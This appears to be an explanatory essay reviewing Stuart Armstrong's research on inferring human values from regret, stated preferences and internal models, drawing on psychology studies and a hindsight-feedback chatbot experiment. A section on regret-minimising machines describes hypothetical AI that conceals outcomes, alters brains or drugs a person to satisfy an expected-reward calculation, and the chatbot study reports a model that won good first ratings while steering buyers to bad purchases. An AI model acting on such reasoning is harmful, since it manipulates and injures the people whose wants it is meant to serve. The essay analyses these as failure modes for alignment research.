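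Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, were happier when they won than when they lost, and they kept track of their earnings. But the result of the wheel they had not picked made no difference to their ratings or their skin conductance. They wanted money but felt no regret about missing it. An observer who took their lack of regret as a sign of satisfaction would wrongly conclude that they did not care which wheel they had picked. Five patients is a small sample, though three others with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reacted much as healthy people did.

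*Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* reports that patients with cerebellar damage had trouble rating their regret, but their choices still avoided it, and they earned about as much as healthy participants. A researcher who looked only at their ratings would have missed something that was still guiding their behaviour. This supports Armstrong's interest in separating feelings of regret from expressions of it.

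However, using bodily signs does not fully solve the labelling problem. To learn which signs go with genuine regret, researchers first need examples of it, and they identify these largely from what people report.

### Regretting everything, and regretting it later

A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice. She would complain whether she got the sword or the iPhone, and the regret assumption would again imply that she does not care which she gets. Regret is informative only if a person is more likely to express it when things have gone against her wishes. If she expresses it 90 per cent of the time either way, hearing it should not change the odds that things went against her wishes.

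Depression may be a milder, real case. *Decision Justification Theory in Depression* (2017) notes that depressed people blame themselves more than healthy people do, although less is known about how they process regret. A machine would need a different factor $k$ for each person, and calculating it would require knowing when that person had got what she wanted.

The same commenter thought the case for regret would be stronger if Armstrong consulted psychological research. One well-known finding is that people regret failures to act more, relative to actions, when they look back over a longer period. In 1994 Gilovich and Medvec asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of the action and the failure to act that they regretted most. When considering the past week, 53 per cent regretted the action more, but only 16 per cent did when considering their whole lives.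 Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, put similar questions to 2,600 visitors at a Chicago museum and found a much smaller shift in the same direction, from 58 to 51 per cent.

Other evidence is also mixed. A 2022 study by Yeung and Feldman, covered in FORRT's replication atlas under *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, found the pattern in three of four designs, with weaker effects. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016) found no evidence that regrets about inaction grow more intense over time.

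The proposed explanation for the shift matters more for Armstrong's proposal than its size. Richardson and Gilovich write that people romanticise what would have happened if they had acted, and that the worries that held them back come to seem less serious. Suppose a woman turned down a job abroad at 25 because she feared being lonely. At 60 she may sincerely regret it, having forgotten how strong the fear was. Her regret then leaves out her wish at 25 not to be lonely.

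People also use the word "regret" for different feelings. *Varieties of regret* describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. If he is right, a machine should give them less weight than the misery of a contestant who has just misspelled a word.

### A good bet that loses

Suppose a woman can bet $10 with a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing her stake. The bet is worth $8 on average, so she takes it, but she loses. She says, "I wish I'd won", and then, "I shouldn't have bet." The first remark accurately describes her reward function, but the second is about her planner and is misleading, because betting was the best choice given what she knew. A machine that treated the second remark as evidence of what she wanted would decline similar bets on her behalf, at an average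 cost of $8 each.

Connolly and Zeelenberg's *Regret in Decision Making* (2002) divides regret about a decision into a comparison of the outcome with an alternative and self-blame for choosing badly. Towers and colleagues found that people who thought their decisions were better justified tended to regret them less intensely. The strength of regret is therefore a poor measure of lost reward. Someone who carelessly loses $100 may regret it more than someone who loses $200 on a sensible bet.

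Hindsight can make a correct decision look like a mistake. Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, discusses ten miners trapped in one of two flooding shafts. A rescuer who does not know which shaft the miners are in can block one shaft, which saves all ten if the guess is right and drowns them all if it is wrong. Leaving both shafts open drowns one miner. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and leaving both open saves nine, so the rescuer should leave them open. After learning where the miners were, the rescuer will think, "I should have blocked that shaft," but that thought relies on information the rescuer did not have when choosing.

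McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, argues that people should reject regret about any decision that was justified by the reasons they had at the time. For example, if Sam loves trying new food and gets sick from an exotic dish, she should reject her regret. But David should accept his regret if he orders a strong cocktail to impress his date, knowing that he reacts badly to alcohol. This test would help a machine decide which regrets reveal real mistakes. However, whether a decision was justified depends partly on what the person valued, which is what the machine is trying to learn.

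Regret about outcomes has better experimental support. Many chatbots learn from ratings that people give before they know whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the customer and supplied the ratings during training.

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot about the products' features. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which measured regret. The researchers also calculated each participant's "true utility", which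 was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants at first rated the two chatbots about equally, although one led people to much worse purchases. Their later judgements reflected this difference much more accurately. The experiment is a useful test of regret because the researchers assigned the requirements and so knew what each participant was trying to get, which Armstrong's observer never knows.

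The test was also easy, because each participant had a simple, fixed goal and no relative to please, and buyers learned exactly whether they had met that goal. The results support using regret about outcomes under these conditions, but they do not show that people judge their own decisions fairly after a good bet loses.

### When wants change

McQueen also describes Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker who once loved finance but now wishes she had worked for an environmental organisation. Joe studied physics to please his parents, although he wanted to study music. Both could say "I regret my career", but only Joe's regret matches what he wanted when he chose. McQueen thinks Joe should accept his regret and Kim should reject hers.

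If a machine took Kim's regret as information about her whole life, it would conclude that her planner had been failing for decades, even though she had been getting what she wanted for most of that time. Armstrong's model can allow for the change in her wants by treating her age as part of each situation, but the regret assumption would then need another rule for deciding which age a given regret is about. Regret also cannot settle whether a machine advising the young Kim should give more weight to her current wants or her later ones, since only the older Kim can look back.

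The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined a related problem with reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it". Such reasoning is often sound, as when someone works tonight because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. But a teenager who has a baby now, rather than waiting until she can give a child a better start in life, will love that child and reasonably be glad she did not wait. Her gladness does not show that having a baby so young was the better choice, because it comes from a love that the choice created. An observer relying on regret would find none, and might conclude that she had chosen well by her own standards at the time.

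### A machine that minimises regret

Armstrong warns that the regret assumption must be balanced with other assumptions, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser". Such a machine tries to make regret rare, rather than using it as evidence of what a person wants and then helping her get it. It can succeed without giving her anything she wants.

A machine could, for example, stop people from finding out what they missed. In Camille and colleagues' experiment, participants could not regret the result of a wheel they never saw. But the healthy participants earned an average of 297 francs in the rounds that showed both wheels and only 69 in the rounds that showed one. Camille and colleagues think regret helped them learn to choose better. A machine might also act on the brain directly. *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* describes changing people's regret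 by applying a weak electric current over the orbitofrontal cortex.

Even without deception or brain stimulation, minimising regret can mean choosing something other than what a person prefers. Schroeder describes Crystal, a doctor applying for specialist training, whose third choice is a famous hospital. If she ranked it third and ended up unhappy somewhere else, she would always wonder whether she could have gone there. She therefore ranks it first and hopes to get her second-ranked choice. Schroeder finds her decision intelligible, and it may be a good one if avoiding regret matters enough to her. But a regret-minimiser would act as if nothing else mattered to her.

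Armstrong and Mindermann also consider machines that change people's behaviour through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose a machine drugs a woman so that she pursues some easily satisfied goal and says she is happy. It could be that she is rational and really wants this goal when drugged, or that her wants are unchanged and the drug has overridden her planner. In the second case, her new behaviour has high technical regret. But if the regret assumption treats her statements as true in every situation, her claim to be happy counts as evidence for the first explanation. Avoiding this mistake requires another exception for context.

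A machine can have a reason to drug her even if it thinks the first account is very unlikely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability it gives that account, let $V_1$ be the reward she gets from being drugged if the account is true, and let $V_2$ be the reward she gets if it is false. The expected reward from drugging her is

$$\varepsilon V_1 + (1-\varepsilon)V_2.$$

Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 whether or not she really wants the new goal, while drugging her is worth 100 if she does and 9.5 if she doesn't. If the probability $\varepsilon$ that she really wants it is 0.01, drugging her has an expected reward of about 10.4, so a machine that maximises expected reward will do it. Treating her contentment while drugged as evidence of what she wants would increase $\varepsilon$, and with it the expected reward of drugging her. To avoid such results, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to find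 a small set of normative assumptions that would rule out most planner-reward pairs without giving the machine a dangerous goal.

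## What Armstrong tried after regret

Regret is only one of many ways people express what they want. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (3 November 2017), Armstrong considered using all of them. A machine would collect many statements about values, along with people's statements about how far to trust them, and fit a model to the whole collection. The result would be, by definition, what people want. Armstrong thought this definition had some use but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases, and it has the labelling problem described earlier. The rest of the post therefore looks at how people decide that something is a mistake.

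### Deciding what is irrelevant

Armstrong concludes that rationality is partly logic but mostly a theory about what doesn't matter. Logically, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should also prefer tea to cocoa. But Armstrong prefers cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody finds this illogical, because the time of day is a good reason to want something different. People call a switch in preference irrational only when nothing that matters has changed.

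Armstrong illustrates the theory with three versions of the anchoring experiment. The first is the usual one, with an irrelevant number. In the second, the vendor compliments or insults the shopper, and Armstrong would bet that shoppers pay more after a compliment. The third is the same as the second, except that participants know the whole exchange, including what they decide to pay, will be broadcast to the world. In every version, something unrelated to the product changes the price. Yet Armstrong calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the broadcast perfectly rational, and puts the private insult somewhere in between. These are thought experiments, so they are evidence of how people classify behaviour rather than of what shoppers would do.

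Armstrong attributes the difference to the stories people tell about themselves, which contain a few complex emotions, such as shame, joy and honour, rather than thousands of small preferences. People tend to call a small, isolated preference a quirk or a compulsion and feel they could lose it without becoming someone else. Anchoring experiments take place in calm, formal settings that give participants nothing to be proud or ashamed of. Their only relevant preference is for the product, so they treat any other influence on the price as an error. Pride also matters when there is an insult, as does reputation when there is a broadcast.

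The commenter who suggested that somebody might enjoy being anchored made the same point about money pumps, a standard way of demonstrating irrationality. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will pay 10p for any swap she prefers. If she starts with tea, after three swaps she has tea again and is 30p poorer, and a trader can repeat this until she runs out of money. That seems irrational, unless she enjoys swapping drinks, in which case she has paid 30p for three small pleasures. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that she enjoys tea might think a café was pumping her for money, since she keeps paying and always leaves with nothing.

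A reward function can reward the swap itself, which is a serious problem for any attempt to define mistakes by logic alone. The degenerate $R_\pi$ rewards everything a person does, so it makes every sequence of choices consistent. Logic can rule out a reward function only after somebody has said which differences between situations are irrelevant.

Armstrong suggested starting with the emotions and narratives that people care about, including regret. Programmers would train a machine to recognise these before letting it read human answers and ask its own questions. The machine would then determine which answers to trust. Armstrong suspected that this would be more stable than letting the machine form its own categories, but he offered no test of it and admitted that different people and cultures would choose different narratives.

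Even a good choice of assumptions would leave gaps. Suppose a shopper offers £12 after a compliment and £8 after an insult. A machine that buys things for her has to decide how much of the £4 difference is pride and how much is error, and it can't work that out from the stories she tells about herself. By the end of November 2017, Armstrong had concluded that such assumptions help narrow down the planner-reward pairs but leave human values underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. Settling those values would be closer to defining them than to discovering them.

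### Catching lies about values

*Using lying to detect human values* (Armstrong, 2018) starts from the observation that people who claim values they obviously lack often grimace and hesitate, just as they do when lying about facts. These signs are puzzling if nobody can ever check another person's values. Armstrong's explanation is that people carry a model of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting others. Their values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about either produces the same signs.

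This suggests training a machine to detect lies about factual matters, then giving it a large collection of statements about values. The normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts. The post does not mention regret, but its method would help with the formal relative, because a machine might detect that a man was only being polite about his iPhone. The method also avoids part of the labelling problem, because researchers can identify factual lies by checking the facts instead of taking the speaker's word.

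Looking for lies would not catch people who deceive themselves. A commenter on *Using lying to detect human values* had mostly seen false claims about values come from people who believed them, such as people who thought of themselves as kind animal lovers and never noticed their own behaviour. Such people would show no signs of lying, and neither would the woman who sincerely regrets turning down a job abroad.

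### Looking inside Alice

In the draft of the theorem paper they first put online in December 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann used shame and regret as their example of a normative assumption. In the published version, they use a poker player, Alice, and the details of how she reaches a decision.

Alice has two kings. The cards on the table include another king and two tens, so she has a full house, which only the other two tens can beat. If Bob's two cards were random, he would have those tens one time in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

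Alice may want money, in which case she has judged Bob's hand by the odds and expects to win. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she has judged his hand by his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, but Alice isn't anti-rational in either case, because she acts sensibly given her beliefs, which differ between the two.

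Armstrong and Mindermann then write each Alice as a short program. The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The love program estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads them would say that the two Alices want different things. This inference is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what can be learned from a policy, because a policy leaves out the steps that produce it. The inference still requires the normative assumption that the steps inside a person's head show what the person wants.

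But reading the program depends on trusting its labels. If "chance of winning" in the love program is renamed "chance of losing", the program calls when the chance of losing is below one half, as somebody who wanted money would. The new label makes sense if Alice thinks Bob bluffs by acting confident when his cards are bad. Philosophers call the question of how a symbol gets its meaning the symbol-grounding problem. It is harder for a brain than for a program because nobody has labeled the brain's parts.

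In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong suggests looking at how a symbol behaves. Suppose Alice's estimate is also higher when her own cards are better, and she corrects it in the right direction whenever Bob turns out to have had a strong hand. It would then be hard to read the estimate as anything except her chance of winning. Armstrong thinks that if an agent's internal symbols are detailed enough and the agent deals well with the world, only a few interpretations will make sense.

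A second example tests this on an agent who deals with the world badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" to get Alice to pick "dolphin" from four words. Alice has a poor model of which words Bob associates with each other, and picks "New York", a coastal city. Each time she learns more about Bob, her model gets worse. Armstrong thinks that whether she is trying to win and failing, or trying to lose, can depend on what surrounds the faulty part. If that part belongs to a larger model that becomes active whenever Alice sees Bob or thinks about him, she is probably trying to understand him and failing.

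The regret assumption left this kind of question open in the case of the sword and the iPhone, because it could not distinguish the honest man from the man who wants to lie and always fails. A researcher who could find a failed plan to deceive in the man's brain could tell them apart. The same research might also identify the indifferent planner, since a man who acted purely by rote would have nothing in his brain that both ranked one gift above the other and affected what he did.

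Readers had pointed out that watching Alice for longer would soon show whether she wanted love or money, for example through her reaction to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, posted in December 2018, Armstrong replied that this works only if Alice is human in the ways people expect. The theorem also allows an Alice who wants love but behaves, in every situation, exactly like the one who wants money. People never consider her because they share assumptions about what humans are like. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since a machine could adopt the assumptions people already make.

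### From a definition to a method

By July 2018, when Armstrong posted *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he was trying to identify the models that people use when they judge themselves and each other, and regret was just one way to do it. Usually only a fragment of such a model comes to mind, like "he's being silly" or "you won't get a promotion with that attitude". Armstrong listed three ways to find these fragments: examining the person's internal model directly, watching for regret and surprise, and trusting certain statements made in certain circumstances. For example, a relaxed, sober person confiding in a computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job who is on stage in front of the whole office.

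Armstrong still considered regret particularly useful, but now because it shows a gap between what a person's model predicted and what happened. He compared this to temporal difference learning, in which a program corrects its predictions whenever they turn out wrong. However, such a gap mainly provides information about beliefs. A woman who wins a raffle is surprised too, and someone who buys a lottery ticket fully expecting to lose may still be sorry when she does. To learn what either of them wanted, an observer also has to know whether the result felt good or bad.

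The AI researcher Rohin Shah included the idea in a survey of possible research, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, in November 2018. Like Armstrong, Shah was puzzled that people so easily tell rational behaviour from anti-rational behaviour. He suggested that people may be born with assumptions that researchers could give to a machine, such as that regret is bad and that lying about values is similar to lying about facts. The assumption that regret is bad differs slightly from Armstrong's proposal, and a machine that took it literally would be close to a regret-minimiser. Shah also suggested assuming that people's words and actions should mostly point to the same wants, with rules for when they conflict, but he knew of no work that had tried to resolve such conflicts.

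The following month, Armstrong explained why no single method would be enough. Choices, stated values, and emotions such as regret usually agree in everyday life. Armstrong compared them to a barometer and a thermometer in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. The two instruments are practically interchangeable there, but they stop agreeing once the town gets rain. A powerful machine would take people into similarly unfamiliar situations, where choosing between regret and stated preferences would be pointless because neither would reliably track what people want. The methods also fail in ordinary cases. For example, people watch frightening films on purpose, so their fear does not show that they wanted to be elsewhere. Armstrong concluded that researchers needed a theory of what human values are to determine when each method works.

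One commenter disagreed, arguing that combining several methods that fail in different ways would work better than relying on any single theory. Armstrong agreed about combining methods but asked how anyone could recognise a failure without a theory.

Armstrong's own theory begins with proto-preferences, a term used in the comments on the "non-human Alice" post. A person imagines a situation and labels some action or outcome in it as better or worse than another, and this mental model together with its label is a proto-preference. In October 2017 Armstrong had treated the regret assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward. The new theory based the definition on these mental models instead, and used evidence such as stated preferences and brain scans to find them. Armstrong hoped a good definition would show when to expect lying, so nobody would have to write the exceptions by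 hand.

A critic in those comments thought Armstrong had only moved the problem, because a machine would have to infer how people infer each other's wants, which is no easier than inferring the wants themselves. Armstrong agreed, but thought a machine that could look inside the brain could do both. The critic replied that the machine would have to decide which models in the brain count. Someone who imagines what a friend wants has a labeled model of the friend in mind, but those labels don't describe her own wants. Neuroscience could not yet draw such distinctions, and Armstrong admitted he had been "a bit glib" about it. The critic was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

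In 2019 Armstrong turned the theory into a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the machine does most of the inference. The machine would collect a person's partial preferences from her mental models, weight them, and combine them into one function to maximise. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less jealous, could change the weights. If she wants to date somebody only because she wrongly expects it to make her happy, the machine would count happiness as what she wants and steer her away from the relationship. Regret could have revealed the mistake only afterwards. Armstrong gave the agenda a better than 10 per cent chance of leading to safe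 AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

When a reader later asked about the algebra in the sword example, Armstrong advised against spending much time on *Normative assumptions: regret* because newer posts had mostly superseded it. That description fits the worked example and regret's place in the definition, but the newer posts did not show that regret was uninformative, and Armstrong continued to list it among the useful methods.

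### Whether a few examples are enough

Looking inside the brain is still mostly impractical, so a machine might instead learn the necessary assumptions from examples. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) described how this could go well. People label a few cases, such as telling the machine that anchoring is a bias. These labels give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, which lets it use everything people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels. Without that rough idea, the machine could treat this writing as just more behaviour to predict, like a dishonest politician's speech, and learn nothing from it about what people want.

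Giving the machine a few labelled cases could also go badly. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble each other, the machine will not learn the boundary between the two from a few examples. It would sort those examples correctly and make large mistakes everywhere else. Armstrong argues that more intelligence would not help, because the categories are not well separated.

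A commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated preferences. If their underlying wants are the same in both, the difference must come from bias. This might reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but the machine would still need some, because the comparison shows that a bias is present but not whether it lies in the choice or the approval.

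Armstrong's most general answer, in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, is that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. People make it instinctively, with the same empathy that once led them to see an angry Thor in a thunderstorm. A machine without this empathy could predict everyone perfectly, decide that all humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. The commenter whose remark prompted the post objected that some preferences are plainly real. He said that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken about the world, whatever numbers a model assigns to the two. He compared preferences to temperature, since some things really are hotter than others even though one scale can represent this with rising numbers and another with falling ones. Armstrong replied that it was enough for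 people to have preferences in a subjective sense, as long as a machine learned to interpret them the way people do.
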